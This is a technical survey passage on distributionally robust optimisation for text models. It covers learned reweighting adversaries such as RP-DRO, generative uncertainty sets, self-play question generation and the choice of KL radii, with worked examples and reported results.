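A pattern that is easy to learn may not be a plausible shift, either. For example, a faulty web scraper might fill 1% of a corpus with fragments of page code. These fragments are very regular, so a language model can learn to make them more common by changing its prediction for the first few characters. The adversary would upweight them as readily as a neglected dialect. A fluency filter could drop every text to which a general language model assigns very low probability, but it would probably remove slang and minority dialects along with the page code.

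## A learned weighting function as the adversary

P-DRO computes the probability of each text under two language models, but the classifier uses only the ratio of these probabilities, as the text's weight. Michel and colleagues (2022) therefore dropped the language models and trained a network to output the weight directly, a method they call ratio-based parametric DRO (RP-DRO).

### The objective

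Let r_ψ(x, y) be the weight that a network with parameters ψ gives to text x with label y. RP-DRO aims to solve

min over θ of max over ψ of E_p[r_ψ(x, y) ℓ(x, y; θ)],

subject to E_p[r_ψ] = 1 and E_p[r_ψ log r_ψ] ≤ κ.

The first condition makes p·r_ψ a probability distribution. Without it, the adversary could double the weighted loss by doubling every weight. The second condition is the usual KL limit, here κ nats. In theory, the uncertainty set contains every reweighting of the data that the network can produce within this limit.

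The adversary network reads a labelled text and outputs a score f. The weight is proportional to exp(f), so it is always positive. On BiasedSST, the film reviews in which "so ," usually marks a negative label, the adversary has the same architecture as the classifier. For a BERT classifier of toxic tweets, Michel and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, as the adversary to save computation.

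Both expectations are over the training data, so the adversary can follow this objective's gradient directly, without needing P-DRO's frozen copy or reversed KL divergence.

### Making the weights average one

The exact way to meet the first condition is to divide exp(f) by its average over the whole training set, but this means running the adversary on every text after every update. RP-DRO instead normalises within each batch of n texts:

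r̃ᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

These values add up to 1, so n·r̃ᵢ averages 1 and plays the part of the likelihood ratio. The adversary maximises

Σ r̃ᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σ r̃ᵢ log r̃ᵢ,

while the classifier minimises the first sum. The second sum replaces the hard KL limit with a penalty, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. Both networks update in the same step, and τ is the only extra setting that needs tuning.

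The table shows a worked example for a batch of four reviews, with all text, losses and scores invented. The classifier has learned the "so ," shortcut, and the last review is mislabeled.

| Review | Label | Loss | Score f | Weight n·r̃ | Best possible weight at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so , a delight" | Positive | 2.0 | 2 | 2.44 | 1.00 |
| "a warm, funny film" | Positive | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
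| "so , slow and pointless" | Negative | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "a joy to watch" | Negative (wrong) | 3.0 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.71 |

The adversary's weights raise the average loss of the batch from 1.30 to 1.91, at a distance of 0.34 nats from equal weights. An adversary that could set each weight freely could raise it to 2.54 with the weights in the last column. Those weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), as in the ordinary KL set, and most of the weight goes to the mislabeled example, with nearly all of it going there at τ = 0.1.

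Michel and colleagues also tried a softer method called self-normalisation. It keeps the raw weights exp(f) and subtracts

β · (log of the average weight in the batch)²

from the adversary's objective. In the example, the average raw weight is 3.03, so the penalty is 1.23β. On BiasedSST, batch-level normalisation had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the best value of β. When the researchers used group labels to choose the checkpoint, the two were about level.

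Self-normalisation is slightly wrong because it pushes the weights to average 1 in every batch, when they should average 1 only over the whole dataset. A batch that happens to contain many rare texts should have a higher average. A very large β forces every batch to average 1, which is possible only if all the weights are 1, so the method becomes average-loss training.

### Batch size

Batch-level normalisation has the same flaw, because a text's weight depends on the other texts in its batch. The second review above has a weight of 0.33 in its batch, but would have a weight of 1 in a batch of four reviews with equal scores. In a batch of one, any text has a weight of 1.

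Michel and colleagues measured the effect on BiasedSST with τ = 0.1 and three runs per batch size. The last column is calculated from the two rare groups' 5% share of the training data.

| Batch size | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Batches with no text from a rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, average-loss training | 33.0% ± 2.3 | 92.4% ± 0.4 | |
| 4 | 37.5% ± 2.4 | 92.3% ± 0.8 | 81% |
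| 8 | 38.1% ± 2.1 | 91.6% ± 0.5 | 66% |
| 16 | 41.7% ± 3.5 | 91.2% ± 0.3 | 44% |
| 32 | 42.3% ± 0.7 | 89.8% ± 1.4 | 19% |
| 64 | 44.2% ± 6.8 | 88.3% ± 2.3 | 4% |
| 128 | 42.3% ± 7.9 | 88.2% ± 2.0 | 0.1% |

Batches of 16 or more gave similar results, given how much the runs varied. The first row is odd because average-loss training had a worst-group accuracy of only 2% in the main experiment on the same dataset. Michel and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have chosen checkpoints differently here, so it is safer to compare the rows with each other than with other results.

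Batch size also limits the uncertainty set. In a batch of n texts, no weight can exceed n, and the weights can be at most log n nats from equal weights, a limit of 1.39 nats for 4 texts and 4.16 for 64. Larger batches therefore allow a stronger adversary, which fits the gradual fall in average accuracy.

### Wrong labels

The learned weighting is meant to find systematic failures and ignore noise. To test this, Michel and colleagues replaced each BiasedSST training label with a random one, with a probability between 0 and 50%. They compared RP-DRO with the KL, chi-squared and CVaR sets, using one setting per method and five runs.

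Randomising 10% of the labels lowered average accuracy from about 85% to 65% for the loss-based sets, but by only about 5 points for RP-DRO. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in Michel's thesis, randomising 20% of the labels lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 75.9% for RP-DRO and from 83.1% to 57.2% for the KL set.

The size of the KL set is enough to explain why training with it collapsed. Randomising 10% of the labels makes about 5% of them wrong, since half of the random labels happen to be right. A distribution in which half the labels are wrong, whatever the text, is then only 0.83 nats away, which is within the experiment's radius of 1. No classifier can beat guessing on that distribution, so predicting 50% for every text gives the lowest worst-case loss over the set. In the experiment, accuracy under the loss-based sets moved quickly towards 50% in all four groups.

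The figures above show RP-DRO's advantage in average accuracy, but Michel notes that its worst-group accuracy seems to suffer from noise. The advantage also disappeared when half the labels were randomised. Every method then performed at chance, although three-quarters of the labels were still correct.

Michel and colleagues also looked at which texts RP-DRO weighted most after one pass over the data, without any added noise. The top ten were all positive reviews that began with "so ,". The ten texts with the highest loss were mostly just difficult, such as a negative review that reads "so, an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss." Positive reviews with "so ," made up 26% of the tenth of the validation texts that RP-DRO weighted most, compared with 9% of the tenth with the highest loss. These reviews are only about 2.5% of the data, so they could fill at most about a quarter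 of either tenth, and RP-DRO's tenth contained practically all of them. This result comes from a single checkpoint on a dataset with a very simple pattern.

### Why the adversary does not find the wrong labels

The obvious explanation is that the network is too small to memorise individual errors. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) argued that a more expressive adversary finds finer regions of error but risks fitting outliers. They also trained a network to weight examples, using tables of personal data such as income records, and found that a linear adversary worked best. Their method still performed worse when the labels were noisy.

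On BiasedSST, size can't be the whole explanation. Randomly mislabelled reviews share no word or topic, but their labels all contradict their sentiment. The adversary takes the label as input and has the same architecture as the classifier. If it learned the classifier's outputs with the signs reversed, it would give more weight to the examples the classifier gets wrong, including mislabelled ones, without memorising any of them.

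Michel and colleagues suspect that timing prevents this. Each network takes one step at a time, so the adversary never fully solves its problem before the classifier changes. The adversary can quickly learn a single word such as "so", but it probably takes about as long as the classifier to learn to judge sentiment.

They tested the idea by letting the adversary take extra steps between classifier updates. For speed, they used a toy problem similar to the two clouds of points from the P-DRO paper, again with a linear classifier. The adversary was either linear or a small network with two or four hidden units. Worst-domain accuracy fell as the number of extra steps rose, and fell most for the largest adversary.

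This supports the practical advice to update both networks together, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation. With a linear adversary, extra steps do not change the solution, so the harm must come from the training process. The training curves show this harm. With one step per network, every run reached the solution where both domains have equal accuracy, but with 100 adversary steps, training failed to converge. With two hidden units, extra steps also made training unstable and sometimes led to a worse solution. Michel and colleagues did not measure whether the weights moved closer to the loss-based ones, and a network with four hidden units is far smaller than the large networks the explanation is about.

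### A set that depends on how training is run

If RP-DRO's network could represent any weighting and were trained until it found the best one, the uncertainty set would be the ordinary KL set, as it would for P-DRO with a perfect adversary. RP-DRO's advantage therefore comes from limits on the network or its training. This means the distributions that influence the classifier depend on the adversary's size, its learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps, as well as on κ or τ.

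RP-DRO seems to work better when its adversary fails to find the worst distribution in the set, which weakens the usual guarantee. A developer then can't say that the classifier's loss stays below some value on every distribution the adversary's network can represent. Changing the optimiser could also change which shifts the classifier is robust to, even if the definition of the set stays the same.

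A person can still check a saved adversary by reading the texts it weights most heavily, since each one defines an exact weighting of the data. A developer with labelled samples from a shift that worries them could also train the adversary's network to distinguish those samples from the training data. With equal numbers of each, the score of a well-trained classifier estimates log(q/p), so this would show whether the network can represent the shift and roughly how far, in nats, the shift is from the training data. It wouldn't show whether the adversary would learn that shift during training.

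*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* is more transparent because it states its limit on the adversary exactly. The adversary can use only mixtures of weighting functions that lie within γ nats of a fixed prior over those functions, and a complicated weighting uses more of the γ nats than a simple one. This makes it possible to prove how the error in estimating the worst-case loss grows with γ. In practice, the adversary is a small network or a linear layer with a penalty in place of the exact limit, so this method does not enforce its stated γ either.

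On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, the linear version had a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 60.2% for CVaR and 70.0% for group DRO, which needs group labels. A simpler method without an adversary, which retrains with extra weight on an early model's mistakes, reached 69.4%. The clearest evidence for the constraint comes from photographs, where loosening it made the adversary worse at picking out the minority group, until it was close to CVaR. The method also handled added label noise better than CVaR on photographs.

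### Recent work on text

The closest methods from 2025 and 2026 keep only part of this design. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for every training example instead of a function that computes weights. It has no adversary and uses some group labels to judge which weights help. Its worst-group accuracy, averaged over two text and two image datasets, was 1.0 point higher than that of an earlier method that used the same labels. The learned weights were mostly close to zero for majority groups and spread towards high values for minority groups, even though the method did not fix each group's total weight.

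Methods for large language models have tended towards simpler weights. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, for instance, computes them from the losses alone. *DataFlex* (2026) notes that the early methods for learning a weighting function were built for classification at moderate scale, and that computing a signal for every example takes more computation as the model and the corpus grow. RP-DRO has the same problem because it trains a second network alongside the first.

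### Compared with a language model

RP-DRO still takes less computation than P-DRO. For a 20-token review, it computes one score, while a language model with a 30,000-token vocabulary computes 600,000 probabilities. Michel and colleagues also had to tune three settings for P-DRO's adversary but only one for RP-DRO. Sharing layers between the two networks would reduce the computation further. Michel and colleagues suggest this for RP-DRO, and *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* already does it by giving its adversary the classifier's features.

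A classifier-style adversary also makes it easy to change the kind of shift. If it reads the text but not the label, its weights can represent only covariate shifts, and it can no longer single out mislabeled examples. On BiasedSST this would make the adversary ineffective, because "so ," is misleading only in combination with the label.

Unlike P-DRO, RP-DRO has no model of the text itself. A developer could sample from P-DRO's language model to see what kind of writing the adversary is moving towards, or use its probabilities to filter texts for fluency. RP-DRO's network can score a new text, but it can't generate text or estimate how likely a text is to be written. This matters little for training, since P-DRO also only reweights existing texts.

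## Sets whose members generate new text

P-DRO and RP-DRO only reweight existing training texts. Two methods from 2026 train the model on examples that the adversary generates, so their uncertainty sets can contain examples absent from the training data. Wen and Yang tested one on electricity data and handwritten digits, and Zhang and colleagues tested the other on stock orders and robot navigation. Neither team tested its method on text, so support for using these methods on text comes from the mathematics and from related work with generated training text.

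### A cap on reconstruction loss

Wen and Yang's method, GAS-DRO (DRO with a generative ambiguity set), uses generators that learn by reconstructing examples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an example into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. A diffusion model adds noise to an example and learns to remove it. Let J(ψ) be the average reconstruction loss on the training data of a generator with parameters ψ. The method solves

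min over θ of max over ψ with J(ψ) ≤ b of E_{q_ψ}[ℓ(x; θ)],

where q_ψ is the distribution of the generator's samples and b is the cap. Wen and Yang prove that

KL(p‖q_ψ) ≤ J(ψ) + R + C,

where R depends on the generator's design and C on the entropy of the data. The adversary can't change either, so the cap limits the KL divergence with the data distribution first, which is the order that permits new examples.

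The adversary can't simply follow the gradient of the loss, because changing ψ changes which examples come out. Wen and Yang use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that treats the model's loss as a reward:

1. Draw samples from the generator and compute the model's loss on each.
2. Make the samples with high losses more probable. PPO compares each sample's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a limit, which was 40% in the electricity test.
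3. Subtract μJ(ψ) from the adversary's objective. The price μ rises when J is above the cap and falls when J is below it.
4. After several rounds, train the model on a new dataset drawn from the generator.

The electricity test used a network trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast carbon emissions per unit of electricity. The 14 test sets came from earlier years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

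| Training | Mean squared error, average | Mean squared error, worst test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 s |
| Average loss with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 s |
| KL set | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 s |
| Wasserstein set | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 s |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 s |
| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 s |
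| GAS-DRO, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 s |

Adding generated data without an adversary gave 62% of the reduction in average error that GAS-DRO achieved with the diffusion model. On the worst test set (Queensland in 2023), it gave only 26% of GAS-DRO's reduction, so the adversary seems to matter more for the worst case.

Wen and Yang trained a very small classifier on 4,096 images from the MNIST dataset and tested it on USPS, a collection of digits from American mail. GAS-DRO reached 71.8% accuracy on USPS, compared with 60.2% for average-loss training, and was almost as accurate on MNIST (85.3% against 85.6%). In this test, the generator encoded a training image, moved the code slightly and decoded the result, so the new image could keep the old label.

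### A set defined by samples alone

GAS-DRO needs the generator's reconstruction loss, which a developer can't compute for a model that only returns samples. The loss is also an average over all contexts, so if medical questions make up 1% of the data, a divergence of 50 nats on them adds only 0.5 nats to the loss.

Generative DRO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids both problems. It takes samples from a frozen generator P in one given context, and its set contains every distribution Q that a second, trainable generator can produce within a given distance of P. The distance is the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance:

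OT_ε(P, Q) = min over π of { E_π[‖y − y′‖²] + ε KL(π‖P × Q) },

S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ OT_ε(P, P) − ½ OT_ε(Q, Q).

Here π is a plan that pairs outcomes from Q with outcomes from P. The KL term favours plans that spread the pairing widely, which makes the distance a smooth function of the samples. Subtracting the last two terms makes the distance from P to itself zero. As ε shrinks, S_ε approaches the squared Wasserstein distance.

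If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the outcome, then with radius ρ and M samples from each generator, the adversary can change the average loss by at most L√(ρ + ε log M). The convergence proof assumes that the search for the worst generator succeeds at each step, which gradient ascent on a neural network can't ensure.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first two were newsvendor problems, one using artificial demand with rare high-demand cases and the other using real sales of 20 retail products. In the third, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians, using the SocialGAN generator to predict their movements. The first numeric column below shows the extra cost relative to that of a decision-maker who knows the true distribution.

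| Method | Extra cost, rare situations | Average cost, retail | Collisions in 200 trips | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator, no DRO | 22.6 | 1,230 | 22 | 200 |
| KL reweighting of samples | 26.6 | 1,459 | 14 | 200 |
| Wasserstein set | 18.4 | 1,213 | 34 | 142 |
| GAS-DRO | 15.9 | 1,712 | | |
| Generative DRO | 9.0 | 1,203 | 11 | 195 |

Extra cost fell by 60%, from 22.6 to 9.0, but total cost in rare situations fell by only 2.5%, from 537 to 523. On the retail data, GAS-DRO ordered about a third more stock than the method without DRO and had the highest cost of all the methods. This result fits the objection about averages, but poor tuning could also explain it.

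The navigation test is the most relevant to text. The Wasserstein adversary could move predicted pedestrians anywhere, including along paths that SocialGAN would not produce. The robot then took distorted routes, collided more often than with no DRO, and missed its goal in 58 trips. Restricting the adversary to a generator's output resulted in 11 collisions, compared with 14 for KL reweighting. That difference could be chance, especially since the 200 trips came from only 50 scenes.

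### The same cap for a language model

GAS-DRO's cap is easier to interpret for a language model than for a VAE or a diffusion model, where the reconstruction loss only bounds the KL divergence from above. For a language model q that gives exact probabilities,

E_p[−log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) is the entropy of the data. A cap of H(p) + κ on the expected log loss is therefore exactly a cap of κ on the KL divergence. Nobody knows H(p) for real text, but it cancels when one compares the adversary with the frozen model q₀ from which it started:

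E_p[−log q] − E_p[−log q₀] = KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖q₀).

If a developer lets the adversary's log loss rise by at most 0.5 nats per text, the adversary's divergence from the data also rises by at most 0.5 nats. The developer should measure the loss on held-out texts, because the adversary could keep its loss low on the training texts by memorising them. The developer can also keep the same inner loop, since PPO is already a standard method for training language models.

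Generative DRO would be harder to adapt because its adversary follows gradients through the generated outputs, and words are discrete. The Sinkhorn divergence also needs a distance between texts, which raises the earlier problem of embeddings that place "I liked it" close to "I did not like it". But it would need only samples from the frozen generator, so the generator could be a commercial model whose probabilities are not available.

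### Why the cap admits junk

Suppose the adversary writes real-looking text half the time and arbitrary junk the other half:

q = ½ p + ½ junk.

Every real text keeps at least half its probability, so log(p/q) is at most log 2 for each one, and KL(p‖q) is at most 0.69 nats per text. This bound holds for any junk and any text length. For texts of 200 tokens, 0.69 nats would raise a perplexity of 20 to only about 20.07.

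Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, made the same argument for images. If a model samples from a good image model 1% of the time and produces noise otherwise, its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, per image below the good model's, while good image models can differ by thousands of nats. They add that the mixture may still classify real images well, because the good model gives them far more probability than the noise does. That does not help in DRO, where the model being trained learns from the generator's samples, 99% of which would be noise.

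A language model can easily represent this mixture. It could assign a probability of one half to some rare symbol as the first token, write junk after that symbol, and continue normally after any other first token. The log-probability of real texts would fall by 0.69 nats at the first token and be unchanged afterwards.

Something besides the cap must have helped keep the adversary's distributions consistent with the data, although Wen and Yang credit the cap. In the digit test, the generator worked from slightly altered codes of real images. In the electricity test, the adversary changed only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 denoising steps. Plausibility therefore has to come from the generator family (the distributions that the adversary's parameters can express) and from how far training can move within it.

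A developer could restrict the family for text by freezing a language model and letting the adversary choose only among instructions, such as "write a complaint in Scottish English" or "write a very short question". The set would consist of mixtures of the model's outputs for each instruction, much like group DRO with generated groups. Junk could appear no more often than the model produces it under the instruction that yields the most junk. The developer would still have to check that the "Scottish" complaints resemble what Scottish customers write.

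Another option is a penalty on KL(q‖r), where r is a frozen reference language model. Suppose a garbled string has a log-probability of −200 under r, and an adversary q generates this string half the time and otherwise samples from r. Then KL(q‖r) is about 99 nats, while KL(r‖q) is at most 0.69. Because r gives some probability to practically every string, the penalty also allows sentences that nobody has collected, which KL(q‖p) would forbid if the training sample were used in place of p. However, text in a dialect that r models poorly is penalized almost as heavily as garbled text.

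### Who labels the generated text?

A generated text needs a correct label, because the adversary can raise the classifier's loss by attaching a wrong one. If a sentiment classifier gives a glowing review a 99% probability of being positive, its loss is 0.01 with the label "positive" and 4.6 with the label "negative".

The cap on KL(p‖q) does not prevent this. In a two-class task, let q be an even mixture of the real data and the same texts with every label flipped. KL(p‖q) is again at most 0.69 nats, but under q each text is equally likely to have either label, so no classifier can do better than chance.

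A reference model that generates labels along with texts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it gives the two labels of the glowing review the same probabilities as the classifier, 0.99 and 0.01. If the adversary maximizes the expected loss minus a penalty of τ per nat of KL(q‖r), it gives each label a probability proportional to r·exp(ℓ/τ). At τ = 1, this is 0.99/0.99 for "positive" and 0.01/0.01 for "negative", so half of its labels for this review are wrong. At τ = 0.5, 99% are wrong.

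The adversary could instead write only the text and leave the label to someone else, but it would still benefit from texts that the labeller gets wrong. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this effect can be even without a trained adversary. The task was natural language inference (NLI), as in MultiNLI. One team member read 50 examples from each of several selections of training data, and disagreed with 4% of the ordinary labels but 54% of the labels on human-written examples that a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had misclassified.

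Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Agreement between labels.** Stacey and colleagues had a language model label each generated example eight times and kept only those with eight identical answers. For their more complex examples, this raised accuracy on difficult test sets by 2.26 points. The filter can't catch errors that the labeller makes every time, and it discards many of the hard texts that a worst-case method is looking for.
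- **Labels that follow from the edit.** In *CoCoGEC* (2026), which concerns grammar correction, a generator changes the context around known errors, and the new text may require only corrections that the original already required. *SALAD* (2025) has a language model change the few words on which the label depends, for instance to turn an entailment into a contradiction.
- **Sources that contain the answer.** In *WIST* (2026), a language model writes questions from a web document that the answering model can't see. A filter checks whether the answers are verifiable, and the question writer gets a penalty for invalid questions.
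- **Human review.** Stacey and colleagues mention earlier studies that used human annotators for this. It is expensive, and in DRO the adversary changes after every update, so people could realistically review its texts only between rounds of training.

### Language models that write harder questions

The closest thing to generative DRO in text is a game between a challenger, which writes prompts, and a solver, which answers them. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, posed it as a true worst-case problem:

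min over challengers of max over solvers of E[R(prompt, answer)],

where R is a reward model's score for the answer. With the negative reward as the loss, the uncertainty set consists of the prompt distributions that the challenger can generate. One Llama 3.2 3B model played both parts, with a special instruction for writing prompts. A KL penalty kept it near its original version, which Kuba and colleagues considered essential for preventing meaningless prompts.

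Even with the penalty, some runs ended in "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most prompts in Python. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point scale, using criteria such as whether the prompt was clear and the answer useful, and added this score to both players' rewards. This stabilised training, but a game no longer finds the worst case when both players share a goal.

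The challenger also moved towards impossible requests. After 500 updates it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and after 1,000 it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

Kuba and colleagues compared their models with the original on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing prompts won 40.9% of the comparisons. Further training with the pure worst-case game lowered this to 40.0%, while the version with the quality score raised it to 43.1%. That version got worse on Koala, the benchmark's subset of typical chatbot queries, probably because the challenger's prompts were too orderly. The drop suggests that the challenger's prompts didn't match real use well, though AlpacaEval doesn't test a specific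 natural shift.

Some other methods don't reward the challenger for complete failure. In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, the reward for a mathematics question is

1 − 2|s − ½|,

where s is the share of the solver's ten answers that agree with the most common one. A question with five matching answers earns 1, and one with nine earns 0.2. The most common answer then serves as the label, and the solver trains only on questions with three to seven matching answers. *WIST* also gives the highest reward at medium difficulty. Neither method solves a worst-case problem. They choose a useful level of difficulty, which keeps the challenger from gaining by writing questions that nobody can answer.

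Aiming for 50% does not remove all bad questions, because an ambiguous question with two reasonable readings could also split the answers evenly. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable challenger can reach its target in ways that teach the solver nothing. An example would be a question whose recorded answer is the result of a coin toss. The paper suggests tying tasks closely to real material and limiting self-play.

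The labels also get worse as the questions get harder. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In *VisPlay* (2025), which applies a similar game to questions about images, estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61%. *J-Zero* (2026) rewards its challenger for tasks that the solver struggles with, and labels one of two answers as better. An independent judge agreed with those labels in more than 60% of non-tied comparisons in every round, but the share declined during training.

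R-Zero still helped at first. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after a fourth. The model's general reasoning score rose from 26.3 to 31.2 with a filter that used the number of matching answers to remove questions that were too easy, too hard or badly posed. Without the filter, it rose only to 26.7.

*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) keeps the worst-case reward but restricts the generator. The generator gets a higher reward when fewer of the solver's attempts succeed, but every question it writes has to follow links in a database of facts. This makes unanswerable and incoherent questions less likely, and is probably the clearest example in text of making a set plausible by restricting the generator family. The resulting set covers only questions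 that can be built from the database, and few users phrase their questions like these.

### Generated training text under natural shifts

The results for these games come from standard benchmarks. Studies that train models on generated text and test them on data from other sources mostly just add the text to the training data and minimise the average loss. Their generators do not target the model's weaknesses. Counterfactual Adversarial Training, a 2023 method described in *Counterfactual Training* (2026), is a partial exception. At each training iteration, it rewrites the examples on which the model is uncertain, so the new text depends on the current model, but it does not define an uncertainty set.

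In the most informative test, Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples from SNLI, an NLI dataset based on image captions, replacing up to 500 examples per label with others. They then measured accuracy on 11 NLI test sets from other sources, five fairly easy and six difficult. Some of the difficult sets were written to fool models, so the easier ones are closer to natural shifts.

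| Training data | SNLI | Easier test sets | Difficult test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| SNLI only | 92.5% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| With simple generated examples | 92.5% | 83.3% | 58.8% |
| With complex generated examples | 92.3% | 82.2% | 60.9% |
| With SNLI examples the model got wrong | 92.3% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| With SNLI examples the model was unsure of | 92.8% | 80.3% | 61.1% |

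Fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on the easier sets. Generated text clearly helped there, but it only brought accuracy back to about the level of the original model. On the difficult sets, every fine-tuned version stayed well below the original model. The complex examples helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on the difficult sets as well (from 65.9% to 68.7%), but not Command R, another commercial model.

Of the methods in the table, selecting misclassified examples is the closest to an adversary, since it picks exactly the texts with high losses, and it gave the worst results on the easier sets. Selecting examples the model was unsure about worked better, and the reader disagreed with only 24% of their labels. This supports R-Zero's choice of examples of medium difficulty over ones the model gets wrong.

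It is less clear why the generated examples helped. Stacey and colleagues also tried texts generated for the same domains as one of the test sets. Accuracy on that test set was 87.8%, compared with 87.9% using texts from other domains, although an older model had written the same-domain texts. If this result holds more widely, generated text may help mainly by adding variety, and imitating the expected shift may add little.

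A generator can also copy the misleading patterns in its training data. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on MultiNLI, had it write new examples, trained a classifier on them, and tested the classifier on HANS, where word overlap is misleading. In 3.9% of the generated entailment examples, every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first, compared with 1.6% of the original ones. Training on the generated examples did not consistently lower accuracy on HANS, but additional original examples usually gave better results.

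Zhang and Pavlick then selected generated examples so that every example with complete overlap was labelled entailment. Accuracy on the HANS examples that contradict this rule fell towards zero. All of the generated examples came from the same generator, so a developer who uses generated text has to check how its patterns relate to the labels, as well as whether each example is sensible by itself.

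## Choosing the size of the set and selecting a model

For most uncertainty sets, the developer has to choose a number that fixes the set's size, such as the radius κ of a KL set or the smallest share α in CVaR. The developer also has to pick one of many checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) without data from the shifted distribution.

### What a KL radius allows

Suppose q is the training distribution restricted to a group with share s. Every text in the group gets weight 1/s and every other text gets weight 0, so

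KL(q‖p) = log(1/s).

A group that makes up half the corpus has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the whole corpus, and one that makes up a tenth has a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats. A KL set of radius log 10 therefore contains every group with a share of at least 10%, including arbitrary collections of unrelated texts.

Michel and colleagues used this limit to select models trained with P-DRO. In BiasedSST, two minority groups contradict the "so ," shortcut, and each makes up about 2.5% of the data. Data restricted to one of these groups has a KL divergence of log 40, or 3.69 nats, from the full data, which exceeds the limit.

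This matters less than it seems, because a large part of the shift still fits. Raising a group's share from s to t, while everything else keeps its proportions, costs

t log(t/s) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − s)).

| Radius in nats | Smallest group that can fill the whole distribution | Largest possible share of a 2.5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 12% |
| 1 | 37% | 45% |
| 2.30 (log 10) | 10% | 77% |
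| 3.69 (log 40) | 2.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 100% |

The KL set of radius log(1/α) contains every distribution in the CVaR set with parameter α, as well as others that the CVaR set excludes. For α = 0.1, a minority group that makes up 2.5% of the data can grow to at most 25% in the CVaR set, but to 77% in the KL set of radius log 10.

Michel and colleagues tried radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for the ordinary KL set. They applied the radius within batches of about 64 texts, where the KL divergence of any reweighting is at most 4.16 nats, so a radius of 10 imposed no limit and the adversary could put practically all the weight on the worst text in the batch.

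### Changes spread through a text

A shift can also change every text a little. The chain rule for the KL divergence adds up the changes token by token:

KL(q‖p) = Σₜ E_q[ KL( q(xₜ given earlier tokens) ‖ p(xₜ given earlier tokens) ) ].

A KL set includes rare topics at a smaller radius than mild changes spread through a text. Suppose customers start to write slightly more informally, a change that adds 0.1 nats per token to the KL divergence. The change is mild because a perfect model of the old style would have a perplexity only about 11% higher on the new texts than a perfect model of the new style. Over 50 tokens, it adds up to 5 nats, as much as restricting the corpus to a topic with a share of 0.7%. At a radius of log 10, the set excludes the informal style for any text longer than 23 tokens but includes a corpus made up entirely of a topic that had a 10% share.

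Raising the radius to 5 nats would admit the new style, but it would also let the adversary put all the weight on any group that makes up at least 0.7% of the corpus, such as the garbled 1% of the toy corpus. Setting the radius per token doesn't solve this. For documents of 500 tokens, 0.1 nats per token adds up to 50 nats, so the adversary could put all the weight on any single document in any realistic corpus.

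Collecting some texts in the new style is more effective. If a share s of the training texts is in that style, they form a group, and restricting the data to that group gives a KL divergence of at most log(1/s) from the full training distribution, however long the texts are. For a 10% share, the bound is log 10. Another option is a two-level set, which limits changes within the groups separately.

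### The cost of a wrong α

In the experiments with reviews and newswire, Oren and colleagues knew the right α for topic CVaR because it was the share of reviews in the training data. When they chose a different value, perplexity on reviews rose by 2 to 3 points, depending on the mixture. With 10% reviews, topic CVaR still beat average-loss training at every α they tried, and the increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to the error in α. When the training data contained only reviews, so that there was no shift, the most cautious α they tried, 0.2, raised perplexity by 2 points.

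This is fairly small compared with the gain of 5.5 points at 10% reviews, but these figures measure performance only on reviews. If a model trained mostly on news is then used mostly on news, its performance on news suffers, since Oren and colleagues' plots show average-loss training doing better on common sentences there.

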